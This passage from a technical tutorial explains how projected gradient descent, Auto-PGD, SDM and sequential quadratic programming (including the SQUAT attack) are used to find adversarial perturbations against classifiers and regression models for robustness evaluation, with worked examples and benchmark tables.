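| −0.5 | 1.25 | 0.807 | 1.2 | −0.16 | local minimum at the edge |
| 0 | 1 | 1.195 | 0 | −4 | local maximum |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.807 | −1.2 | −0.16 | clean input |
| 1.5 | 3.25 | 0.054 | −0.249 | 0.72 | global minimum at the edge |

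Without a budget, the attacker could choose u = 2 or u = −2 and match the target exactly. Within the budget, the best point is u = 1.5, which raises the standard deviation of the prediction from 1.12 to 1.80, still short of the target of 2.24. J is still decreasing in u at that point, but the budget does not allow a larger u.

At u = −0.5 the slope is positive, so J would fall if u moved further left, but the budget forbids that. The KKT conditions hold there, with a multiplier of 1.2. J has the same value as at the clean input because it depends on u only through u². An attack that ends at this point has used its whole budget without lowering J, and an evaluator might wrongly conclude that the model's uncertainty is hard to manipulate. The local maximum at 0 separates the two minima. A quarter of the permitted interval lies to its left, and descent in small steps from anywhere in that quarter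 ends at −0.5.

The objective is smooth and its feasible set is convex, so the difficulty comes from the curvature, which is negative wherever |u| is below 0.521. The clean input lies just inside that range. An unmodified Newton step from there would go left, towards the maximum, although J falls to the right.

This problem also has a shortcut to the global minimum. J falls as v rises, up to v = 5, and v cannot exceed 3.25 within the budget, so minimising J is the same as minimising −u² subject to (u − 0.5)² ≤ 1, a quadratic over a one-dimensional ball. The second derivative of its Lagrangian is −2 + 2λ. At u = 1.5 the multiplier is 1.5 and the second derivative is 1, which confirms the global minimum. At u = −0.5 the multiplier is 0.5 and the second derivative is −1, which rules that point out. The shortcut relies on the mean weight being zero. Otherwise the predicted mean also changes with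 the input, so J no longer depends on the variance alone and the attacker needs a general solver.

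## Projected gradient descent

PGD is the simplest of the three solvers. In the version that Mądry and colleagues used for ℓ∞ attacks on classifiers, a run goes as follows:

1. Start at a random point x₀ in the feasible set.
2. Compute g, the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, at the current point xₖ.
3. Take a step of size α to the point u = xₖ + α sign(g).
4. Move to the feasible point nearest to u, and call it xₖ₊₁.
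5. Repeat from line 2 until the run reaches its limit of K steps.

A careful implementation stores the point with the highest loss so far, because the last point may have a lower loss. Each step takes one forward and one backward pass through the model. An attacker who maximises a loss is, strictly speaking, doing gradient ascent, but the literature uses "PGD" for both ascent and descent.

### Why the step uses only signs

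Near the current point, a change δ raises the loss by roughly g·δ. The steepest step is the δ of size at most α that maximizes this product. Under the ℓ∞ norm, each entry of δ can vary independently between −α and α, so the sum Σ gᵢδᵢ is largest when each δᵢ is α times the sign of gᵢ, which is the step in line 3.

*Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) gives the steepest steps for other norms. Under ℓ₂ the step is αg/‖g‖₂, which keeps the proportions of the gradient. Under ℓ₁ the whole step goes into the entry where the gradient is largest in magnitude. With g = (3, −1) and α = 0.1, the steps are (0.1, −0.1) for ℓ∞, about (0.095, −0.032) for ℓ₂ and (0.1, 0) for ℓ₁.

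*Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (Tao, Long and colleagues, 2025) explains a weakness of the sign step by writing it as a rescaled gradient step, which divides each entry of the gradient by its absolute value. Each entry then has size 1 however small the gradient is, so a fixed step never gets shorter as the search approaches an optimum. If the loss peaks at 0 and the search is at 0.05 with a step of 0.1, it will jump between 0.05 and −0.05 forever. This does less harm when the optimum is at a corner of the ℓ∞ ball, because the projection then keeps the search there.

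### Projecting back into the feasible set

Let δ = u − x be the change from the original input after the step. Leaving aside the limits on pixel values, the nearest point in each ball is easy to compute:

- For ℓ∞, clip every entry of δ to lie between −ε and ε.
- For ℓ₂, multiply δ by ε/‖δ‖₂ if it is longer than ε.
- For ℓ₁, if the absolute values add up to more than ε, reduce each of them by the same amount λ, stopping at zero, with λ chosen so that the total is exactly ε. Finding λ takes about as long as sorting the entries.

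Pixel values must also stay between 0 and 1. Under ℓ∞, each entry δᵢ must therefore lie between max(−ε, −xᵢ) and min(ε, 1 − xᵢ). Liang and colleagues prove that in this case, clipping to the ball and the pixel range, in either order, gives the exact projection. Under ℓ₁ and ℓ₂, projecting onto the ball and clipping to the pixel range in sequence is generally not exact.

Suppose two pixels have values 0.9 and 0.5, the ℓ₁ budget is 0.4 and the proposed change is (0.5, 0.4). The brighter pixel can increase by only 0.1 before it reaches the maximum value of 1.

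| Method | Resulting change | Budget used | Distance from the proposed change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, then pixel range | (0.10, 0.15) | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| Pixel range, then ball | (0.05, 0.35) | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Exact projection | (0.10, 0.30) | 0.40 | 0.41 |

All three results are feasible, but projecting onto the ball first leaves more than a third of the budget unused. That projection subtracts 0.25 from each entry to meet the budget, and the pixel limit then reduces the brighter pixel again without increasing the other.

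Earlier ℓ₁ attacks used this shortcut. Croce and Hein proved that it never ends further from the original input, in ℓ₁ distance, than the exact projection, and often ends closer. The attack therefore misses part of the feasible set. They also showed that the exact projection takes essentially the same time as projecting onto the ℓ₁ ball alone, and using it improved almost every attack they tried.

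Pixel limits also change the steepest ℓ₁ step. It now takes the entries in order of gradient size, largest first, and pushes each to the end of its range until the budget runs out. For a random image, this changes more than 2ε entries on average, which is at least 24 of CIFAR-10's 3,072 at the usual ℓ₁ budget of 12. Croce and Hein's attack starts by changing a fifth of all entries at once, to make fast progress, and changes fewer later. A stronger version spends 30% of its steps with a budget of 3ε and another 30% with 2ε, then projects the result into the true feasible set and finishes there.

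For ℓ₂, the attack in AutoAttack first clips the image to the pixel range and then scales the perturbation down to fit the ball. Scaling moves the clipped image towards the original image, which is valid, so it cannot push a pixel out of range and the result is always feasible. Liang and colleagues found that this order approximates the exact projection much better than the reverse order.

### What the convergence guarantee covers

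The theory of PGD concerns steps along the actual gradient, without the sign. Let f be the function to minimise, such as the negative of the loss. It is L-smooth if its gradients at any two points differ by at most L times the distance between them. For such a function,

f(y) ≤ f(x) + ∇f(x)·(y − x) + (L/2)‖y − x‖²

*Lecture 15* (Chen, 2024) derives PGD from this inequality. The point x⁺ that minimises the right-hand side over the feasible set is exactly the result of one PGD step of size 1/L from x. The gradient mapping, G(x) = L(x − x⁺), measures how far the step moved. G equals the gradient if the step stays inside the set, but at the edge it leaves out the part of the gradient that pushes against the constraint. G is zero exactly when x is a stationary point.

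Suppose that the feasible set is closed and convex, that f is L-smooth on an open set containing it, and that f has a finite minimum f* there. Then K steps of size 1/L satisfy

min ‖G(xₖ)‖² ≤ 2L(f(x₀) − f*)/K

where the minimum is over k = 0, …, K − 1. *Broximal Gradient Descent* (2026) states the result in this form, and the proof is short. Because the set is convex and x⁺ is its nearest point to x − ∇f(x)/L, the product ∇f(x)·(x⁺ − x) is at most −L‖x⁺ − x‖². Substituting this into the inequality above shows that each step lowers f by at least ‖G(x)‖²/(2L). All K steps together cannot lower f by more than f(x₀) − f*, so the average of ‖G‖² is at most 2L(f(x₀) − f*)/K, and the smallest value cannot exceed the average.

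*The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (2020) describes this as a folklore result and gives a bound on the number of steps. Bringing ‖G‖ down to a tolerance τ takes at most 2L(f(x₀) − f*)/τ² steps, so a tolerance ten times smaller may need a hundred times as many. A bound in *Projected gradient methods for nonconvex and stochastic smooth optimization* (2024) has one term that shrinks like 1/K² and another that shrinks like 1/K. The slower term is proportional to the strongest negative curvature, so a mildly non-convex problem can be almost as quick to solve as a convex one.

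The theorem guarantees only that at least one iterate is nearly stationary, and that iterate may be a saddle point or a poor local optimum. The guarantee also does not apply to most PGD attacks in practice. A ReLU network's gradient jumps at the borders between linear regions, so no L exists for it, and the theorem does not cover sign steps. Even for a smooth network, L is usually unknown.

### PGD on the running example

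The one-covariate regression attack from the previous section meets the assumptions. On the permitted interval, |J″| is largest at u = 0, where it equals 4, so L = 4 and the theorem's step is 0.25. A step of 0.5 is also safe because only positive curvature can make a descent step overshoot, and J″ is at most 1.27.

Starting from the clean input with a step of 0.5, PGD does the following:

| Step | u | J′(u) | u − 0.5 J′(u) | After projection |
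|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | −1.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 1.1 | −0.628 | 1.414 | 1.414 |
| 3 | 1.414 | −0.314 | 1.571 | 1.5 |

Any further step would go beyond 1.5, so the projection returns the search to 1.5, which is the global minimum. With the theorem's step of 0.25, the search reaches this minimum in six steps, although the theorem only guarantees a gradient mapping of size 0.25 or less after 100 steps.

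When PGD starts at u = −0.1, the slope is positive, so it moves left to −0.296. The next step reaches −0.785, which is projected to −0.5, where PGD ends. Every start below 0 ends at this point. A start at 0 never moves, because the gradient there is zero. The gradient mapping is zero at all three end points, so the evaluator cannot use it to tell which of them is the global minimum.

### Step size, momentum and Auto-PGD

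With sign steps, the step size limits how much of the feasible set a run can explore. At a budget of 8/255 and a step of 2/255, a pixel needs eight steps to cross from one side of the ball to the other. A much smaller step may keep the search close to its starting point, while a much larger one may make it jump back and forth over a good point.

Croce and Hein ran PGD for 1,000 steps with step sizes from ε/100 to 2ε on robust MNIST and CIFAR-10 models. Most runs levelled off after a few steps at a loss below the best attainable. Runs with very small steps avoided this early plateau but did not reach a higher loss. Running for 1,000 steps is therefore weak evidence that an attack is strong.

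Those runs already included momentum, which carries part of the previous move over to the next. Croce and Hein first compute an ordinary PGD step to a point z and then set

xₖ₊₁ = Proj[xₖ + 0.75(z − xₖ) + 0.25(xₖ − xₖ₋₁)]

If the search jumps from side to side, consecutive moves point in opposite directions and partly cancel, while moves in a consistent direction add up.

Their Auto-PGD method keeps this update and also chooses the step size. It begins with a step of 2ε, the full width of the ball, and decides at fixed checkpoints whether to halve it. In a run of 100 steps the checkpoints come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. Auto-PGD halves the step if either of these holds:

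- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The step size did not change at the last checkpoint, and the best loss has not improved since then.

After halving the step size, the search returns to the best point found so far. Large steps early in the run explore the whole feasible set, and small ones later refine the best candidate. The user sets only the number of steps, and the checkpoints are fractions of that number, so a longer run also explores for longer. In the experiments, runs with more steps raised the loss more slowly at first but eventually reached higher values.

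Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of ordinary PGD (three step sizes, each with and without momentum) on 43 models. Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 models with cross-entropy, 37 with the margin loss and 35 with their DLR loss. On average, it lowered robust accuracy by only 0.8 percentage points more than the strongest fixed-step version with cross-entropy, and 1.9 points more with DLR. Its main benefit is that users don't have to guess the right step size for each new defence. Most of the models on which Auto-PGD lost had misleading or vanishing gradients, and a constant step of 2ε worked best on those.

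### Recent variants

Tao and colleagues proposed a smoother alternative to the sign in December 2025. Their method, AdaMI, adds up past gradients into a momentum vector m and divides each entry of m by the square root of a running average of that entry's squares. If the average includes only the current step, the result is the sign of m, as in the older attack MI-FGSM. If it also includes earlier steps, an entry that has recently been large gets a shorter step once it shrinks. The overall step size also falls as 1/√t, where t is the step number.

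They proved that the average of AdaMI's points converges to the best loss if the loss is concave, and argued that concavity is a reasonable assumption on a small feasible set. But the cross-entropy loss of a ReLU network is convex within each linear region, as the previous section explained, so the assumption is doubtful for such networks and the proof gives little assurance about attacks on them.

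Tao and colleagues used an undefended ResNet-34 network to compute changes to 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with a budget of 8/255 and ten steps, and then tested the changed images on other networks. MI-FGSM fooled Inception-v3 on 36.8% of the images and AdaMI on 38.4%. Adding AdaMI's rescaling to NCS, a much stronger transfer attack, raised the rate from 62.8% to 64.5%. These small gains are useful to an attacker who cannot see the target model. On ResNet-34, MI-FGSM and AdaMI both succeeded on every image and plain PGD on 98.7%, so the experiment could not show whether AdaMI is better for evaluating a defended model when the evaluator has full access to it.

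Sequential Difference Maximization (SDM), which Liu and colleagues published in May 2026, keeps the ordinary sign step but changes the loss during the run. The first stage lowers the probability of the true class. Each later stage uses a loss that pushes down one competing class, starting with the second most probable class, so that the leading wrong class can gain. Each stage starts where the previous one ended. A run of 500 steps has four cycles, each with five stages of 25 steps.

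SDM is designed to avoid points that have a high cross-entropy but that the model still classifies correctly. On one CIFAR-10 model, PGD failed on 190 images where the Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded. SDM failed on only 20 of these.

Liu and colleagues then compared the attacks on ResNet-34 networks with four kinds of adversarial training. The table gives average success rates on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, with 500 total steps per attack.

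| Attack | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| PGD | 49.3% |
| Auto-PGD | 50.1% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 52.5% |
| SDM | 54.3% |

SDM's lead over Carlini–Wagner was less than half its lead over Auto-PGD, which suggests that much of the gain comes from using a loss other than cross-entropy. Under ℓ₂ budgets, however, Carlini–Wagner was usually the weakest of the four methods, and SDM still led.

SDM's advantage also depends on the perturbation budget. Auto-PGD is slightly ahead on CIFAR-10 from 16/255 upwards in the paper's own results, although the paper describes SDM as the strongest attack at every budget. At 16/255, Auto-PGD succeeded on 92.93% of images and SDM on 92.63%. The results for short runs are hard to interpret because Liu and colleagues divided Auto-PGD's steps among five restarts. They report that it does badly with 20 steps or fewer, but each of those runs had at most four steps.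 SDM also needs settings for cycles, stages and steps, which they chose by experiment and which may need adjusting for a new model.

### How much random restarts help

In the running example, a uniformly random start fails a quarter of the time, so the chance that five independent runs all fail is (1/4)⁵, or about one in a thousand. In general, if each run succeeds with probability p, n independent runs all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ.

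The evaluator of a real network does not know p, which can be extremely small. Suppose the attacker in the running example could change 100 covariates, and each contributed its own copy of J to the total. A random start puts any one covariate on the right side of 0 with probability 3/4, but the chance that it does so for all 100 is about 3 in 10 trillion. No practical number of restarts would find the global minimum.

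The results would also look reassuring, because the final losses would cluster tightly, without outliers. A typical run would get about 75 covariates right, with a standard deviation of only 4.3, and almost all of 100,000 runs would get between 57 and 93 right. The best attack would still be much stronger than any attack these runs found.

When Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times, the final losses were tightly clustered. The end points were about as far apart as random points in the ball, and the perturbations were nearly orthogonal. Along the line between two end points, the loss dipped in the middle but remained well above its value at a random point. So the runs found many separate maxima of similar height. This would happen if no better maximum existed, but it would also happen in the 100-covariate example.

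*Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) reports that most attacks still benefit from restarts, especially against models trained for robustness. Its own attack, FAB, restarts at half the distance from the original input to the closest successful change found so far, which focuses the search where a smaller change could be. An evaluator should also include the unaltered input among the starting points, because in the 100-covariate example that start leads straight to the global minimum.

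Changing the loss sometimes helps when adding restarts does not. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) examined four CIFAR-10 images that withstood 20 restarts of 200 PGD steps each. An attack that aimed at individual wrong classes fooled the model on all four. The paper plotted the ordinary loss around the images and found it smooth. Over a large part of the ball, however, its slope led PGD away from the region containing adversarial examples, so most random starts would have moved in the wrong direction.

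Control engineers face the same uncertainty when they use PGD. Havens, Keivan and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting PGD Attacks for Stability Analysis of Large-Scale Nonlinear Systems*, search a ball of starting states for the one that leaves a controlled system furthest from rest after a fixed time. A single unsafe state proves that the ball is too large. To argue that a ball is safe, they run PGD from several random states and take the worst result. This gave a good estimate of the safe region in many of their simulations, but they call it a heuristic without a strong global guarantee.

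### Why gradient search often works on networks

PGD fools most undefended networks within a few steps, even though it is a local method and the problem is non-convex. This is partly because an attack rarely needs the global optimum. Liang and colleagues point out that the usual budgets are well above the robustness radius of many images. For those images, the feasible set contains a whole region of misclassified inputs, and the attack succeeds if it reaches any point in that region. Missing the global optimum matters mainly for images whose radius is close to the budget.

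The shape of the loss also helps projected gradient descent, at least on adversarially trained networks, where Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that the loss is nearly linear over the feasible set.

In *Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries*, Deng, He and colleagues (2020) studied PGD on a network with random weights and a single hidden layer of softplus units, where the attacker maximises a squared error within an ℓ₂ ball. They proved that if the layer is wide enough and the ball small enough, then with high probability PGD comes close to a local optimum in a polynomial number of steps. The gradient does not vanish inside the ball, so PGD keeps making progress until it reaches the boundary, which has no saddle points where it could get stuck. They also found that the local optima lie closer together when the inputs are smaller in scale, which may partly explain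 why restarts end at similar losses.

The theorem's conditions are far from those of a real evaluation. It assumes an untrained network whose width grows at least as fast as d^2.5, where d is the number of inputs. For a 784-pixel MNIST image, that is about 17 million hidden units before any constant factor. The theorem also concerns a local optimum, so it does not rule out a much better one elsewhere.

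### Where PGD breaks down

PGD stalls where the loss is flat, and rounding is only one cause of flatness. In the control problem that Havens and colleagues studied, the cause is the length of the simulation. If a stable system runs for long enough, it returns to rest from almost any initial state, so the final state hardly depends on the initial one and the gradient almost vanishes. A shorter simulation restores the gradient but is a poorer test of stability.

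Poor scaling makes PGD slow. Suppose the objective is a quadratic with curvature 100 in one direction and 1 in another. The step size must be about 1/100 to remain stable in the steep direction. Each step then removes only 1% of the remaining error in the shallow direction, so PGD needs 69 steps to halve that error. Sign steps correct for differences in scale between individual pixels, but they do not help when the steep and shallow directions are combinations of many pixels, as the eigenvectors of a network's Hessian generally are.

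If the feasible set is non-convex, a point may have more than one projection onto it. For instance, if the attacker must change the input by an ℓ₂ distance of exactly ε, the original input is equally far from every permitted point and has no unique projection. The convergence proof also fails, because it uses the convexity of the set to show that every step lowers f. The University of Waterloo's course notes *Projected Gradient* use the white-box attack as an example and allow for both convex and non-convex sets.

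The most common obstacle is the lack of a fast projection. Liang and colleagues note that for most distances other than ℓ₁, ℓ₂ and ℓ∞, nobody can derive a formula for the projection. This rules out ordinary PGD for perceptual distances, which compare two images by a neural network's internal activations.

The min-radius form has the same difficulty even with an ℓ₂ distance. Projecting the original image onto its feasible set means finding the nearest misclassified image, which is the problem the attacker is trying to solve. FAB avoids this by replacing the decision boundary with a linear approximation at every step. It can then quickly project onto the approximate boundary within the pixel range, but only for ℓ₁, ℓ₂ and ℓ∞.

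## Sequential quadratic programming for smooth objectives

Sequential quadratic programming (SQP) avoids two of PGD's weaknesses when the functions are smooth. It linearises the constraints, so it needs no projection, and it uses second derivatives to account for differences in curvature between directions.

### From Newton's method to the quadratic subproblem

Suppose first that all the constraints are equalities, h(x) = 0. The Lagrangian is L = f + λᵀh, with one multiplier per constraint, and the KKT conditions are

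∇f(x) + Aᵀλ = 0 and h(x) = 0

where each row of A is the gradient of one constraint. Newton's method solves a system like this by replacing every equation with its linear approximation at the current point. Let H be the Hessian of L with respect to x, d the step and λ⁺ the new multipliers. The old multipliers cancel, which leaves

Hd + Aᵀλ⁺ = −∇f(x) and Ad = −h(x)

These are also the KKT conditions of a simpler problem:

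minimise ∇f(x)ᵀd + ½dᵀHd over d, subject to h(x) + Ad = 0

A Newton step on the KKT conditions gives a stationary point of a quadratic subproblem with linear constraints. SQP extends this to inequality constraints by adding c(x) + ∇c(x)ᵀd ≤ 0 to the subproblem. The solver finds the step d and the new multipliers, moves to x + d and builds the next subproblem there.

*Unifying nonlinearly constrained nonconvex optimization* (Vanaret and Leyffer, 2024) notes that, under reasonable assumptions, SQP converges quadratically near a local minimum once the set of active constraints stops changing. The error after each step is then roughly proportional to the square of the error before it. For instance, if the budget in the running example is raised to 2, the attacker can reach the exact match at u = 2. Starting from u = 1.5, SQP reduces the distance to this solution from 0.5 to 0.15, 0.018 and 0.0003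 in three steps. PGD with a step size of 0.5 needs about 40 steps to get as close. This precision rarely matters in the max-loss form, where any misclassified point is enough, but it matters in the min-radius form, where the result is the size of the perturbation.

H is the Hessian of the Lagrangian, so it includes the curvature of both the objective and the constraints. In a max-loss attack with an ℓ∞ budget, the constraints are linear, so H is the Hessian of the negative loss. In the min-radius form with the objective ½‖x′ − x‖², the objective contributes an identity matrix, and the constraints contribute the network's curvature, weighted by their multipliers.

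### A min-radius attack step by step

The two-variable classifier from the first section shows what the second derivatives add. The attacker minimises ½(δ₁² + δ₂²) subject to m ≥ 0, where m = 2δ₁² + δ₁ − δ₂² − 2. The Hessian of the Lagrangian is diagonal, with entries 1 − 4λ and 1 + 2λ, where λ is the constraint's multiplier. The smallest perturbation that causes an error is (0.781, 0).

The table shows two runs from the misclassified point (1, 0.5) with an initial multiplier of zero. One always uses the identity matrix as its Hessian, and the other uses the exact Hessian. Their first steps are the same because the exact Hessian is the identity when λ = 0.

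| Step | Identity as Hessian | Exact Hessian |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0.5) | (1, 0.5) |
| 1 | (0.721, −0.144) | (0.721, −0.144) |
| 2 | (0.773, 0.057) | (0.776, 0.011) |
| 3 | (0.779, −0.022) | (0.781, 0.00004) |

The linearised constraint brings both runs close to the decision boundary, but they differ in how quickly they find the nearest point on it. At the solution the multiplier is about 0.19, so the Lagrangian's curvature along the boundary is 1.38. Using the identity matrix sets this curvature to 1, so each step overshoots, leaving an error 38% as large with the opposite sign. If the true curvature were above 2, the overshoot would grow from step to step unless the solver shortened its steps.

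After the first step, every point in the table has a slightly negative m, so the model still classifies it correctly. SQP satisfies its constraints only in the limit. An evaluator should therefore run the model on the final point and, if necessary, move the point slightly further so that it crosses the boundary.

### Making SQP work far from a solution

The derivation assumes that the starting point is close to a solution. Farther away, the quadratic model can be badly wrong, so a practical solver needs several safeguards.

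Negative curvature causes the most trouble. *Convexification Schemes for SQP Methods* (Gill and Wong, 2014) notes that when the Hessian has negative eigenvalues, the subproblem may have no finite minimum or many local ones, finding even a local minimum is NP-hard in general, and the resulting step may not improve the solution. For these reasons, many solvers use a positive definite Hessian, which has only positive eigenvalues and makes the subproblem convex. Such a Hessian also limits the step length, which, as Stanford's *SQP Methods* (2019) points out, makes the quadratic model more accurate.

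*On the Practical Implementation of a Sequential Quadratic Programming Algorithm* (2026) lists several ways to obtain such a matrix. Damped BFGS builds one from changes in the gradient, without computing second derivatives. The other methods modify the exact Hessian. Suppose its eigenvalues are 3 and −2:

- Adding 2.1 times the identity gives 5.1 and 0.1. A bound computed from the entries of the matrix, the Gershgorin bound, can show how much to add.
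- The smallest sufficient change raises only the negative eigenvalue, giving 3 and, for example, 0.1.
- Mirroring reverses the sign of the negative eigenvalue, giving 3 and 2.

The choice affects step length. An eigenvalue of 0.1 allows a very long step in a direction where the model is unreliable, while adding to every eigenvalue shortens steps in directions that needed no correction. Gill and Wong propose adding curvature only when the subproblem solver encounters a direction that lacks it.

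A solver also needs a rule for accepting or rejecting a step, because a step can lower the objective while violating the constraints. A merit function combines the two into one number, such as the objective plus a penalty weight times the total violation. The solver accepts a step if the merit function falls by at least a set fraction of the decrease that the model predicted. A filter needs no penalty weight and instead stores pairs of objective and violation values from earlier points. The solver accepts a new point only if, compared with each stored pair, it lowers either the objective or the violation by at least a small margin.

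If the solver rejects a step, it can use a line search or a trust region to find another. A line search keeps the direction and tries shorter steps, for example half the length and then a quarter. This works only if the direction initially leads downhill. Vanaret and Leyffer note that line-search methods therefore require positive curvature along the active constraints. A trust region instead limits the length of d in the subproblem, and the solver shrinks the limit after a rejection. The limit keeps the step finite even when the curvature is negative, so a trust-region method can use the exact Hessian.

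Finally, the linearised constraints may conflict with each other or with the trust region. In the two-variable attack, the linearised constraint at the unaltered input is −2 + d₁ ≥ 0, so no step shorter than 2 satisfies it. At (−0.25, 0), the gradient of m is zero and the linearised constraint becomes −2.125 ≥ 0, which no step can satisfy.

One remedy is to add elastic variables, which let the step violate a constraint but penalise the violation. If the solver uses the identity as its Hessian and the penalty is large enough, it first moves from (−0.25, 0) back to the unaltered input. The linearised constraint is useful again there, and the solver goes on to the closest misclassified input. Another remedy, feasibility restoration, temporarily drops the objective and minimises the violation. It can fail at (−0.25, 0) because the violation has zero gradient there. A solver that checks only first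 derivatives may stop at that point and report that the problem is infeasible, although an adversarial change of size 0.78 exists.

General-purpose SQP solvers combine these safeguards differently. The following table draws on Vanaret and Leyffer's comparison.

| Solver | Subproblem | Acceptance test | Step control | When constraints conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLSQP | Strictly convex | Merit function | Line search | Asks the step to remove less of the violation |
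| SNOPT | Strictly convex | Merit function | Line search | Elastic variables |
| filterSQP | May be non-convex | Filter | Trust region | Feasibility restoration |

### SQP on the running example

In the one-covariate regression attack, the clean input is u = 0.5, where J has slope −1.2 and curvature −0.16. An uncorrected Newton step is −(−1.2)/(−0.16) = −7.5, which leads to u = −7. Newton's method steps to the point where the quadratic model's slope is zero, which is a maximum when the curvature is negative.

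This step also shows why a solver must check constraint violation as well as the objective. J falls from 0.807 at the clean input to 0.701 at u = −7, so a test based on J alone would accept the step, even though it exceeds the permitted range by 6.5. A merit function with a penalty weight of 1 rejects it by a wide margin. A line search in the same direction cannot find a feasible point that lowers J, because J is at least 0.807 at every feasible point to the left of the clean input.

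The SQP subproblem includes the budget:

minimise −1.2d − 0.08d², subject to −1 ≤ d ≤ 1

The minimum is at d = 1, so SQP reaches the global solution, u = 1.5, in one step, whereas PGD with a step size of 0.5 took three. At u = 1.5, the next subproblem returns d = 0 and a multiplier of 0.249, which confirms that the KKT conditions hold.

The outcome is less certain from u = −0.25, where the slope is 0.872 and the curvature is −2.556. The subproblem is now

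minimise 0.872d − 1.278d², subject to −0.25 ≤ d ≤ 1.75

The subproblem has a local minimum at each end. The left end, with a model value of −0.30, leads to the poor local optimum at u = −0.5. The right end, with a model value of −2.39, leads to u = 1.5. A solver that finds the global minimum of the subproblem crosses the hump at zero and solves the attack, while one that starts at d = 0 and goes downhill ends at u = −0.5. The merit function would normally accept either step, because both lower J.

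Replacing the curvature with 1 makes the subproblem convex. The bound then shortens the step from −0.872 to −0.25, and the search again ends at −0.5. Any positive curvature has the same effect because it makes the step go against the slope. Correcting the Hessian makes SQP a dependable local method but prevents it from crossing the hump. At u = 0, where the slope is zero, a solver with corrected curvature does not move, while a global subproblem solver using the exact curvature of −4 moves to 1.5.

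A trust region can remove the same advantage. At u = −0.25, the subproblem's global solution also lies to the left if the radius is below about 0.93.

If the solver finds the global minimum of every subproblem, only starts below about −0.377 end at the poor optimum. These starts make up about 6% of the permitted interval, compared with 25% for PGD. With one variable, the solver only has to check the two ends and any interior minimum to find the global minimum. In general, no comparably simple method exists for the thousands of variables in an image, so this improvement may not carry over.

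### SQUAT, an SQP attack on image classifiers

*Foolbox* (2017), a Python library of attacks, included an early attack based on SLSQP, a general SQP solver. The attack minimised the squared ℓ₂ distance within pixel limits while constraining the loss for the target class to equal a set value. This removed the search over penalty weights that the earlier L-BFGS attack needed. *Trust Region Based Adversarial Attack on Neural Networks* (2018) proposed a trust-region attack for classifiers and suggested a version with second derivatives for networks with non-linear activations. The second-derivative version outperformed the gradient-only one in fewer iterations.

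Beuzeville, Buttari and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial attacks via Sequential Quadratic Programming*, built an attack called SQUAT around the SQP subproblem itself. It uses the min-radius form with a target class j:

minimise ½‖x′ − x‖² subject to Cᵢ(x′) ≤ Cⱼ(x′) for every class i

where Cᵢ is the classifier's output for class i. For an untargeted attack, the user can run SQUAT against every wrong class and keep the smallest change.

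Plain SQP sometimes failed to find an adversarial image or found one too far from the original, so Beuzeville and colleagues made three changes. They start from a randomly chosen image of the target class instead of the original image. This image already satisfies the constraints, so the first subproblem always has a solution. They then run about 2,000 steps with the identity matrix as the Hessian, which avoids second derivatives. Finally, they switch to the exact Hessian of the Lagrangian, for about 20 steps on average on one of the networks. They take only a fixed fraction of each step, α in the first phase and β in the second. The published algorithm has no merit function, line search or Hessian correction.

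They tested SQUAT on the first 500 MNIST test images, using a small convolutional network trained in three ways: normally, on adversarial examples from the DDN attack, and with TRADES, a form of adversarial training for ℓ∞ budgets. They compared it with FAB, the Carlini–Wagner attack, DDN and ALMA, an augmented Lagrangian attack from *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (Rony, Granger and colleagues, 2020). The table gives the median ℓ₂ distance of the adversarial images (smaller means a stronger attack) and the approximate number of passes through the TRADES network per image.

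| Attack | Normal training | DDN training | TRADES | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQUAT | 1.22 | 2.53 | 1.55 | 18,000 | 36,000 |
| ALMA | 1.24 | 2.48 | 1.44 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 1.28 | 2.59 | 2.41 | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| FAB | 1.29 | 2.61 | 1.63 | 8,000 | 40,000 |
| DDN | 1.31 | 2.55 | 1.80 | 4,000 | 4,000 |

SQUAT found the smallest changes on the normally trained network, but its median change was less than 2% below ALMA's. ALMA did better on both adversarially trained networks, by 2% and 7%, using less than a sixth as many passes as SQUAT. SQUAT beat the other three attacks on all three networks.

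The pass counts also show why this design does not scale. Each of the 2,000 first-phase steps takes one forward and ten backward passes. Beuzeville and colleagues assume that computing the full Hessian takes one forward and one backward pass per pixel. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so 20 Hessians need about 15,700 passes in each direction. For a 224 × 224 colour photograph, 20 Hessians would need about three million passes in each direction, and each Hessian would take up about 90 gigabytes in 32-bit arithmetic. These figures exclude the time to solve the subproblems. They also cover only one run, so attacking each of the nine wrong classes separately would take nine times as much computation.

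The heavy computation is partly due to the subproblem solver, OSQP, which requires the whole Hessian. Beuzeville and colleagues suggest using solvers that approximate the Hessian or require only its product with a vector, which takes much less computation.

### What the second derivatives contributed

Beuzeville and colleagues don't report how SQUAT performs if its first phase continues with smaller steps, so we don't know how much, if at all, the second derivatives used in the second phase strengthen the attack.

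Second derivatives may not have helped much, because the network, SmallCNN, uses ReLU units. If the constraints use its raw scores, their second derivatives are zero within each linear region. The exact Hessian is then the identity matrix, and the second phase differs from the first only in its step fraction. If the constraints use softmax probabilities instead, the Hessian is different, but the decision boundary is still flat within each linear region. Second derivatives could then help the search approach the boundary but not move along it. Beuzeville and colleagues do not specify which outputs they used.

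The step fraction also removes SQP's rapid final convergence. With β set to 0.15, each step covers only 15% of the distance to the subproblem's solution. Near the optimum, about 4% of the error remains after 20 steps, whereas three full steps were enough in the two-variable example. As printed, the algorithm also scales the new multipliers by β, which reduces the weight of the network's curvature in the Hessian to 15% of its proper value.

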